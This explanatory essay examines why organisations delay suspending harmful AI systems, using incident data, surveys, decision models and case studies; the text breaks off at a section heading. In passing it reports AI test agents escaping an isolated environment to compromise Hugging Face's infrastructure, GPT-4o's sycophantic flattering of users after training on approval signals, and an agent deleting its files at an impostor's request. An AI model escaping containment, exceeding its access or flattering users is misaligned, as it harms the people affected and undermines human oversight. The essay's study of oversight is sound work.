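# Why organisations hesitate to suspend harmful AI systems, and how to make stopping possible

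## What suspending an AI system involves and how often it happens

Suspending an AI system means taking it out of use, with the possibility of restarting it later. When a benefits agency's software cuts people's care and nobody can explain why, or a chatbot starts insulting its users, someone has to decide whether to keep the system running while others look for the cause. Very often it keeps running. The people who see the harm may lack the power to stop it, and those who have that power may prefer to wait or may not realise that the decision is theirs.

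Developers and deployers share most decisions about suspending an AI system. The developer, called the "provider" in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, builds the system or the model inside it. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or benefits agency, uses the system in its own work. Other parties include the firms whose computers run the system, and the courts and regulators that can order a halt. The press and some draft laws use the term "kill switch" for any technical means of halting a running system, but the term does not specify who may use it or when.

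### From one rejected output to a permanent end

The mildest intervention is an override, in which a person rejects one output but the system stays in use. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) note in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that some social workers whose agencies screen calls with an AI tool have overridden it to reduce disparities in the final decisions. An override helps the person whose case it is, but the next case goes through the same tool and may be handled by a colleague who accepts the score.

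An organisation can also limit a system, leaving it on but narrowing what it does or whom it serves. *Manage*, part of a risk playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives as examples business rules that restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts and lower top speeds for autonomous vehicles. A limit works only if the operator can separate the dangerous use from the rest. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous technology, describes how the US government ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access in stages, and worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the safety bypass that the government had pointed to.

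Withdrawal has a narrower meaning in Article 3 of the EU AI Act than in everyday use. It means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems already with deployers, and means returning them to the developer, taking them out of service or disabling their use. Anyone drafting an order or a contract needs to distinguish the two, because a withdrawn product can keep running in hospitals that have already installed it.

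The last possibility is to end a system for good. Johnson and colleagues call this abandonment, and define it as a decision by those with jurisdiction over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. They contrast it with repair, which assumes that the system should exist and needs fixing. Such a decision can be hard to enforce. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Model files are easy to copy, and the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

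| Step | What changes | Who can usually take it |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A person rejects one output; the system stays in use | Frontline user |
| Limit | The system runs on with fewer functions, users or settings | Manager, developer, regulator |
| Suspend | The system goes out of use and may return | Manager, developer, cloud host, court, regulator |
| Withdraw | Supply stops; copies already in use may run on | Developer, regulator |
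| End for good | The organisation gives the system up | Senior management, developer, court, regulator |

The frontline user usually sees the harm first but has the least power to stop it. A manager at the organisation deploying the system can stop its use there, but can't control the model or other customers' use of it. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol; the mall took its robots off patrol within days. A developer can suspend a system for all users at once, as Microsoft did the same year when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of the first racist and antisemitic posts. A cloud host can close an account or shut down servers, though it may know little about how the system is affecting people.

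Courts and regulators can overrule an unwilling owner, but a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. In Australia, a court set aside a debt from the government's automated "robodebt" scheme only after the government had stopped raising debts by that method. Agencies with licensing powers can act earlier. In 2021 California's motor-vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

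Control is even more scattered with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment account. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt one. The developer typically controls the model and the servers that run it. The deployer controls the agent's connections to outside tools, and either the deployer or a cloud operator controls the server that runs the agent's own program. Chip makers or regulators have some control over the processors, and a utility or data centre supplies the electricity. The agent's work can continue after a halt at one of these places. If the developer stops the model, instructions already issued may still go through. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find a different route. Halting the agent also cannot undo messages or payments that have already gone out.

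In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, but it could act only on its own systems. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, did not trace them to its test until four days later.

### Why a working switch is not enough

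Perez begins with a much simpler machine than an AI system, an escalator with a marked stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in the Boston area, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People passed him and the button, but nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes, though one case cannot prove that the campaign led to the faster response.

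An escalator is also about as easy to stop as a machine can be. The danger is visible, people can press the stop button without permission, and a halted escalator is generally safe. An AI system in an office may have none of these advantages. Perez divides the problem into four questions, only the first of which is about the stopping mechanism: what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

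Johnson and colleagues describe a case from Arkansas that shows how the other three can block a stop. The state adopted an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, and many disabled beneficiaries lost hours they depended on. One of them wrote in to ask for the algorithm to be turned off and for people to do the assessments again. This was technically possible, but no one in the state could explain why this person's hours had fallen, so the beneficiary had experienced the harm without knowing its cause. The officials who could have acted resisted. The algorithm ran for three years, until a state court invalidated it after a campaign by beneficiaries, lawyers and journalists.

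People with both the authority and the evidence to stop something may still not stop it. Aviation rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach and go around, and pilots have the authority and the means to do so. Yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. These pilots lack willingness, and a better mechanism for stopping would not change that.

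Organisations also have to keep unauthorised people from stopping a system. Perez reports a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An organisation that lets anyone stop a system at any time has to either accept that impostors will sometimes do so or find a way to check who is asking.

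NIST's risk framework is voluntary, and the agency is now revising it. As Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* sets out its text, an organisation needs both mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a failing system and people who know that doing so is their job. Binding rules on stopping AI systems are rare. Perez found them in seven of forty AI-governance instruments.

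### How often anyone stops a harmful system

For a long time, the evidence on stopping AI systems consisted of individual stories. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues assembled 40 cases of contested algorithms from several countries. Of these, 24 had ended by the time of writing, some within hours of the discovery of harm and others after years. This 60% share is not a success rate, because the researchers chose algorithms that had already ended or that critics had called to end, and for which they could find enough public documents to build a timeline.

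Perez tried to measure how often AI systems are suspended across a much larger set of cases, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Neither model saw the other's answers. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports, and first coded whether the AI was central to the harm. This screen removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. The models then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled some disagreements personally, others by six fixed rules, and the rest by a convention that worked against the article's argument.

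In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, halted the system | 76 | 6% |
| An agency or government ordered a halt | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 | 3% |
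| No stop, although one was available | 340 | 28% |
| No stop: the means existed, the authority did not | 506 | 42% |
| No stop: the technology did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Kill switches in the strict sense, meaning cutoffs built into the system, made 32 of the 241 stops. People and institutions made the other 209. No incident was coded as one in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

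As well as refusals to act, "no stop" covers withdrawals made after the harm was complete, so the 972 include the mall that docked its robots within days. They also include a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, too quickly for any manager to step in. The distinction is not always easy to follow. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, even though it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

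The 340 incidents in the sixth row are the most directly relevant to why organisations hesitate. In these cases, someone could have stopped the system, by a switch or by a legal power, and did not. They make up more than a third of all the incidents without a stop, and they outnumber stops of every kind combined. Missing authority is more common, at 506 incidents. A typical example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and its racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but it had become part of bail and sentencing in several American jurisdictions, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed its use at sentencing in 2016, with cautions.

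The boundary between these two groups is unclear when a company could switch off its own harmful system but no law obliges it to. Such a case could count as one where a stop was available but unused, or as one where the authority to require a stop was missing. The two models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. In some of the "missing authority" cases, the operator's own system produced the harm, including biased pictures from the image generator DALL-E Mini and posts on X by the chatbot Grok. It seems that only their own choice kept those operators from acting, so the figure of 340 may understate how often an owner who was free to stop chose to carry on.

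The split is also uncertain because Perez treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap by definition, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take it down and a remedy that works across borders. Where the models disagreed over whether a stop had been available, this rule decided 78 of the 506 cases. If those 78 were moved to the unused group, the two groups would be almost equal, with 428 incidents lacking authority and 418 in which nobody used an available stop.

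The rule affected more than those disagreements, because the models also applied it on their own, and both cited it in about 249 of the 506 cases. If the real obstacle to stopping deepfakes is the lack of reliable screening technology, all of these cases would count as technical gaps, which would then outnumber legal ones by 375 to 257. The safer conclusion is that unused stops and missing authority are both common, and that which is more common depends a good deal on how one classifies deepfakes.

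The pattern reverses for physical harm, even under the study's own rules. Among the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, authority was the missing element in 92% of those with economic harm, 90% with societal harm and 83% with informational harm, but only 20% with physical harm. The share also fell as systems became more autonomous, from 87% for tools that do not act on their own to 58% for systems that assist a human decision and 14% for autonomous ones. A car or robot that moves among people may need a sensor or cutoff that nobody has built yet, and giving a manager the right to stop it will not help when there is only half a second to act.

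These splits rest on small numbers, however, with 64 incidents in the physical group and 35 in the autonomous one, and Perez had not planned the breakdown in advance. The physical group is also more varied than its name suggests. Of its 51 technical gaps, 18 involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and in these a person might well have had time to step in.

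Overall, autonomous systems were stopped most often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for assistive systems and 18% for tools without autonomy. Perez leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of systems that act alone or because those systems are more dangerous. The two models' labels also agreed least on autonomy and type of harm.

The reliability of the remaining results varies by question. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was a modest 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no such score for the split between missing authority and missing technology. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The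 headline figure is better supported. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically on every question, nothing stopped the system in 83%.

The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, so it is not the chance that a given organisation will leave a harmful system running. When a manager quietly switches off a faulty tool, journalists have nothing to report. Deepfakes and misinformation are also more visible than a bad score in a benefits file, so they make up more of the database. The study shows that stops are rare among AI harms that became public, but it cannot show how many harms early stops prevented.

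### How quickly organisations think they could stop

ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide how quickly their organisation could shut down an AI system if a security incident called for it. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer.

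The European answers look similar. Of the 681 professionals ISACA (2026) surveyed there between 6 and 22 February, 59% did not know and 21% said half an hour or less.

"Do not know" is weaker evidence of unreadiness than "cannot", because a privacy officer may have no idea how long a shutdown takes even if an engineer in the same organisation could do it in a minute. The question was also about security incidents, such as an intruder taking over a system, which are easier to recognise as emergencies than a slow run of unfair decisions. If anything, organisations are probably less ready to stop a system that is making unfair decisions. The answers are also respondents' beliefs, which were not checked with timed drills.

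The people polled were auditors and security staff, whom a manager would be likely to call first when an AI system goes wrong. Yet 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know.

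## How targets and fear of blame favour leaving a system on

A manager may have clear authority and a working way to suspend a harmful AI system, and still have good personal reasons to leave it on. Suspending it causes immediate problems, such as a backlog, an overtime bill or an angry call from the director who bought it. The harm prevented would often have fallen on people outside the organisation, and managers rarely get credit for preventing it. An organisation can identify these pressures by listing how each possible outcome would affect everyone involved, and then how it would affect the person who decides.

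### What the manager stands to lose

The manager can stop the system or leave it on, and the system either is or is not causing the harm.

| | The system is causing the harm | The system is not causing the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Stopping cost S | Stopping cost S |
| Leave it on | Avoidable harm H | No cost |

Let S be the total loss from stopping the system, including slower service and the expense of extra staff. Let H be the avoidable harm, meaning the damage that stopping now would prevent, excluding damage already done. Let p be the probability that the system is causing the harm. Stopping leads to a loss of S whether or not the system is causing the harm. Leaving it on leads to a loss of H with probability p and no loss otherwise, so the average loss is p × H. Stopping therefore has the smaller average loss when p × H is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than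 S/H.

Suppose a benefits agency suspects that its software is wrongly cutting people's payments. Suspending the software would cost €200,000 and, if the software is at fault, prevent €5 million of harm. Suspension is therefore justified if the probability of fault is above 4% (200,000 / 5,000,000), so the agency should act on a suspicion that falls far short of proof.

The manager in charge weighs different costs from the agency. Suppose the whole cost of stopping counts against the manager's budget and performance figures, but the manager expects to be held responsible for only a fifth of the harm, because most claimants will never complain and the supplier will take some of the blame. The manager then compares €200,000 with p × €1 million, and stops the system only if p exceeds 20%. If the real probability is 10%, a manager who calculates correctly will still leave on a system that the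 agency ought to stop.

Now add a personal penalty, worth €300,000 to the manager, for a stop that proves needless. It could be a lost promotion or a reputation for panicking. The manager pays it only if the software turns out to be innocent, which has a probability of 1 − p, so stopping is worthwhile for the manager when:

p × 1,000,000 > 200,000 + (1 − p) × 300,000

Collecting the terms in p gives p × 1,300,000 > 500,000, so the threshold is about 38%.

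| Manager's position | Probability needed before stopping |
|---|---|
| Bears all of both costs, as the agency should count them | 4% |
| Answers for a fifth of the harm and all of the stopping cost | 20% |
| The same, with a €300,000 penalty for a needless stop | 38% |
| Penalty removed | 20% |
| Penalty removed, and share of the harm raised to four fifths | 5% |
| Penalty kept, and share of the harm raised to four fifths | 12% |

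A promise not to punish needless stops lowers the manager's threshold from 38% to 20%, which is still five times what it should be. Also making the manager answer for four fifths of the harm lowers it to 5%. In this example, greater responsibility for harm has a larger effect than the promise, since it would lower the threshold to 12% even if the penalty stayed in place. If the penalty were above €750,000, the promise would have the larger effect.

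The agency could also reach the 4% threshold without making anyone more liable. If a central budget paid four fifths of the stopping cost, the manager would bear a fifth of each cost, or €40,000 for stopping against p × €1 million for leaving the system on. The decision is distorted because the manager bears a larger share of one cost than of the other.

Nobody in a real organisation knows these figures precisely, but an auditor can usually find out whether they favour stopping the system or leaving it on. The auditor can start with the manager's written targets and bonus terms, then check whose budget pays when people have to do the work by hand. It also helps to ask whether and how a victim's loss could be traced back to the decision, and what happened to the last person who stopped something and turned out to be wrong. The same exercise works for a frontline employee, a supplier's account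 manager or an official at a regulator. It takes p as given, though, and a manager whose staff do not pass on bad news will underestimate p as well.

### Attachment to one's own decision, and blame for acting

Psychologists have proposed two further reasons to expect delay that would apply even if the incentives were fair. One is escalation of commitment, people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action that they chose themselves. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw how the divisions had performed and split another $20 million between them. Students gave the most to the originally chosen division when they had chosen it themselves and it had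 done badly. Staw's explanation was that they were trying to justify their earlier decision.

The result has not held up well. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues closely repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online and reported partial support.

| Average given to the division chosen first, out of $20 million | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
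|---|---|---|
| First choice had gone well | 11.5 million | 9.0 million |
| First choice had gone badly | 8.4 million | 7.0 million |

People did give more to a division they had picked themselves, but they gave less after bad results. Those who had picked a division that then did badly gave it less than half of the available money, although this combination had produced the most commitment in 1976. People may also have given more to the division they picked simply because they still saw the merit that presumably led them to pick it. The same team also failed to replicate a 2007 finding that responsibility and the possibility of regret cause escalation.

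Białek and colleagues, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. It seems reasonable to expect the person who championed an AI system to be somewhat slower to give it up than a newcomer. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that failure itself makes people more committed.

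The other proposed reason is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron, in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), told students about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In one version, the player recommends a salad dressing his opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. Many students thought the recommendation was worse, although the intention and the result were the same.

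This finding has replicated better. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (2020), repeated the experiment with 313 people and again found that participants condemned the act more than the failure to act, by a little under half a standard deviation. For a manager, switching the system off is the act. If a claimant goes unpaid because of the suspension, the manager caused it, whereas an underpayment by the software looks like the software's fault. If colleagues and journalists judge in this way, the manager is right to expect more blame for the unpaid claimant than for the underpaid one, and the penalty in the worked example is realistic. However, the participants were judging a stranger in a short story, and people may be much less forgiving of an official who has a duty to prevent harm and does nothing.

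Feldman and Wong argued from four experiments that negative feedback makes people want to act, whatever the action is. Participants were more inclined to escalate when the experimenters described escalation as acting and withdrawal as not acting than when the labels were reversed (the combined effect was 0.37 standard deviations). A manager facing complaints about an AI system can satisfy this urge by ordering a patch or retraining while leaving the system on. Calling a suspension a "safety action" instead of a "pause in service" might therefore make managers slightly more willing to suspend a system, though the experiments did not involve running AI systems.

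### When the figures look good

The evidence for the role of incentives is firmer than the evidence for the role of psychology, and some of the clearest comes from OpenAI's account of a release it had to reverse. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

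OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the automated evaluations looked good before the launch. So did an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage from a small group of users trying the new version with those from other users. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no evaluation for it. The company had to choose between the favourable results and a few testers' unease. It launched the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

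The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model, so its results were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the sycophancy that should have stopped the release would have improved the model's score.

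OpenAI stopped the update quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the stopping rule's terms, p had risen sharply once the public was using the model, and S was low because the earlier version was ready to take over. Withholding the update a week earlier would have caused even less disruption, but OpenAI then had only a feeling as evidence against the update.

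OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Its account doesn't discuss growth targets, but *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries (The New York Times, November 2025), does. Employees told the reporters that the sycophantic version had stood out in testing partly because users were more likely to return to it each day. The article also reports that in October 2025, six months after the rollback, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and that one of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who objects to a model that people enjoy is therefore opposing something that could help colleagues meet a growth target.

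### Targets tied to the system's own output

Former staff of the US company naviHealth say the pressure fell on individual employees. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital stays for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing home.

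Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Internal documents showed that in 2022 case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. The company applied it to the combined total for each case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days in total could stay for 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed another week, the others would have to leave early to make up for it.

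A physician made the final decision, but case managers assembled the records, ran the algorithm and chose whether to press for more days or recommend that the insurer stop paying. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, which included the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. If these accounts are right, an extra day in the nursing home counted against the employee who asked for it, while the patient bore the risk of going home too early.

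Such a target could also hide the evidence that managers would need to suspend the tool. When staff adjust patients' stays to match a prediction, the prediction will appear accurate, and the records will not show disagreements that might have revealed a fault.

UnitedHealth denies that the system works this way. It told STAT that it does not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so, and that length of stay was one of several measures it used to assess employees. In a later court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group maintains that only physicians refuse coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that their pay does not depend on how many requests they refuse. Care coordinators, who do the work that STAT attributed to case managers,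 may approve care but not deny it.

Even on this account, the coordinators' incentives could matter, because coordinators decide which cases to send to a physician. About 2,000 of them work with some 122 physicians. UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, so the tool can influence when a refusal comes even if no one uses it to decide whether to refuse.

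Patients and the estates of patients who had died filed the lawsuit against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. Both depend on the insurer's written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

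In March 2026, a magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators and medical directors. The company had argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant. Records like these are worth requesting to find out what pressures staff are under. The judge cited a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. It is unclear from this figure how much of the increase was due to nH Predict, because other things also changed when naviHealth took over the reviews.

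No court has decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) states that, as of August, the parties had not questioned any factual witnesses under oath or argued over whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the magistrate judge let the company add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

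From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software calculated the profile from answers a clerk entered, and the clerk could change the result. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. Accounts of the scheme attribute this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Clerks may also have agreed with most of the profiles, or changed a person's answers until the software gave the result they wanted, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that they were afraid. Whatever the reason, their formal right to overrule the software gave unemployed people little protection in practice. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis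 of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

### Why organisations give systems up

Incentives can also favour stopping. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems, either during development or after release. They searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of abandonment, fewer than 5% of the total. In 77 of those cases, the organisation had already deployed the system.

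Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the 91 cases, most often discrimination or threats to privacy and security. About half the cases involved outside pressure, such as a public backlash, expert criticism or press investigations, and about two in five involved legal or regulatory concerns. A lack of resources contributed in only four cases, as far as the public record showed. The researchers left out systems that had come back into use, so their results describe permanent endings better than temporary suspensions.

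Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 developers and managers, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead but that respondents thought should have been abandoned. Respondents cited development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, in 14 of these 17 cases, organisational matters in nine, a shortage of resources in nine, ethical concerns in three and legal concerns in one. Most respondents knew of no set process for deciding whether to continue with a system.

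One of the five systems that continued was a tool for extracting details from leases. The respondent had warned of hallucinations (invented facts), but the client wanted to try an AI solution first. The survey had too few respondents, recruited through open calls, to show how common this is. The contrast with the public cases is still plausible, because projects that companies quietly drop for lack of money rarely make the news, and companies that drop a project after a scandal may prefer to give a different reason. When Stanford University took down its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, a spokesperson mentioned the cost of keeping it running.

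An employee who wants a system stopped has reason to count its costs as well as its victims, because an argument about cost may persuade a manager who was unmoved by one about fairness. In the stopping rule, any money an organisation saves by switching a system off is subtracted from S, the cost of stopping. If the agency in the example would save €150,000 in licence fees and staff time spent correcting errors, its stopping cost would fall from €200,000 to €50,000, and its threshold from 4% to 1%. For the manager who answers for a fifth of the harm, with no penalty, the threshold would fall from 20% to 5% if the savings counted towards the manager's own budget.

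The same lever can also end systems worth keeping. Chappidi and Singh point out that a well-designed and useful system may run into practical difficulties, and that abandoning it then is a loss.

### When reluctance is right

A manager may hesitate out of concern for the people the system helps. Software that underpays some claimants may be paying thousands of others correctly and on time, and if nobody can do the work by hand, suspending it will leave all of them waiting. These losses belong in S. If late payments would cost claimants €1 million on top of the agency's own €200,000, the threshold rises from 4% to 24%, and a manager is right not to act on a 10% suspicion. The size of the claimants' loss depends heavily on whether the organisation has kept another way of doing the work.

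Waiting can also be right when a good test is available. Suppose that the €5 million of harm would build up at €100,000 a day, that the probability of a fault is 10%, and that an engineer can settle the question in two days. Stopping at once costs €200,000 whether or not the software is at fault. Testing first costs nothing if the software is not at fault. If it is, the agency loses €200,000 to two more days of harm and then another €200,000 to the suspension, so the average cost of testing first is 10% of €400,000, or €40,000. Testing first is better even though 10% is above the 4% threshold, because that threshold applies only to a choice between stopping now and never stopping.

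The advantage of waiting for the test disappears after 18 days, when the average cost of waiting reaches €200,000, the same as that of an immediate stop. The Arkansas home-care algorithm described by Johnson and colleagues ran for three years. An ongoing investigation justifies leaving a system on only if somebody has set a date for the result and will act on it.

Adding up costs in euros also hides who bears them. A two-week delay for ten thousand people and the loss of home care for fifty disabled people might come to the same sum, but most people would accept the delay to prevent the loss. An organisation that shares this view should give severe and irreversible harm extra weight in H, which lowers the threshold again.

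An organisation should not try to remove all the pressure against stopping. A manager who answered for the harm but bore none of the losses from stopping would suspend the system at the slightest suspicion, and people waiting for their payments would suffer. To tell a justified delay from a self-protective one, a reviewer can ask the manager to write down who would lose what during a suspension. If the list contains only the department's own targets, the manager is probably not delaying for the sake of the people the service helps.

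## How warnings fail to reach or move the person in charge

The stopping rule assumes that the manager has a realistic estimate of p, the probability that the system is causing the harm. Managers mostly form that estimate from what other people tell them. A caseworker notices a debt that makes no sense and tells a supervisor, who decides whether to pass it on. Suppose that four people in turn have to pass the warning on, and each does so 70% of the time. The warning will reach the top about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the person there may still not act on it.

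Researchers who study failing IT projects call people's reluctance to pass on bad news about a project the mum effect. They use the term deaf effect for cases where a decision-maker receives the bad news and carries on anyway. Cuellar's *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007) traces the second term to a study of auditors whose reports of serious problems had changed nothing.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

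*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an early experiment on the mum effect that varied how much damage silence would cause and how badly people on the project had behaved. The model accounted for 24% of the variation in willingness to report, according to *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007), a dissertation that Keil supervised.

In one of Park's later experiments, 159 students imagined that they had found major defects in a software project and had to decide whether to tell the boss at once. In half of the versions, an outside supplier had written the faulty code and would take the blame for any delay, while in the rest the student was responsible for the code. The delivery date was either one month or twelve months away.

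Park concluded that people report more readily when they can blame a supplier. The direct link was weak, at 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean that a change of one standard deviation in the cause goes with the same change in the outcome. Willingness to report was more strongly linked, at 0.49, to the students' sense that reporting was their own job. A close deadline made them somewhat more likely to think that someone ought to speak up. The full model accounted for 32% of the variation in willingness.

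In another of Park's experiments, 250 students read one of eight descriptions of a company and imagined finding a bug that nobody else on the project knew about. The descriptions differed in how the project manager took bad news, whether the company had formal channels for criticism, and whether its top managers resembled the student in age, gender and ethnicity. Park measured how strongly each student believed that speaking up would be pointless or dangerous, a belief he called a climate of silence.

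| Link | Strength |
|---|---|
| Manager reacts badly to bad news → climate of silence | 0.48 |
| Top managers unlike the employee → climate of silence | 0.18 |
| Centralised decisions and no formal channels → climate of silence | 0.14 |
| Climate of silence → willingness to report | −0.56 |

This model accounted for 51% of the variation. The manager's behaviour mattered far more than the formal channels, so a new reporting form may not achieve much under a manager who punishes bad news. However, the students read an explicit statement of how the manager reacted, whereas employees have to guess from what happened to the last person who spoke up. Reading a sentence about formal channels in a story is also a poor substitute for having a channel that people have used and found to work.

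None of these students had a job to lose, and they were only saying what they would do. Their only choice was whether to tell the boss, while a real employee might work late to fix the fault, ask a colleague or wait for the supplier. In the experiment with the supplier, the average stated willingness to report immediately was 5.3 out of 7, so most students leaned towards speaking up. The experiments help to explain why some people are more reluctant than others, but they can't be used to estimate how many of an organisation's staff are keeping quiet.

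### Why managers hear a warning and carry on

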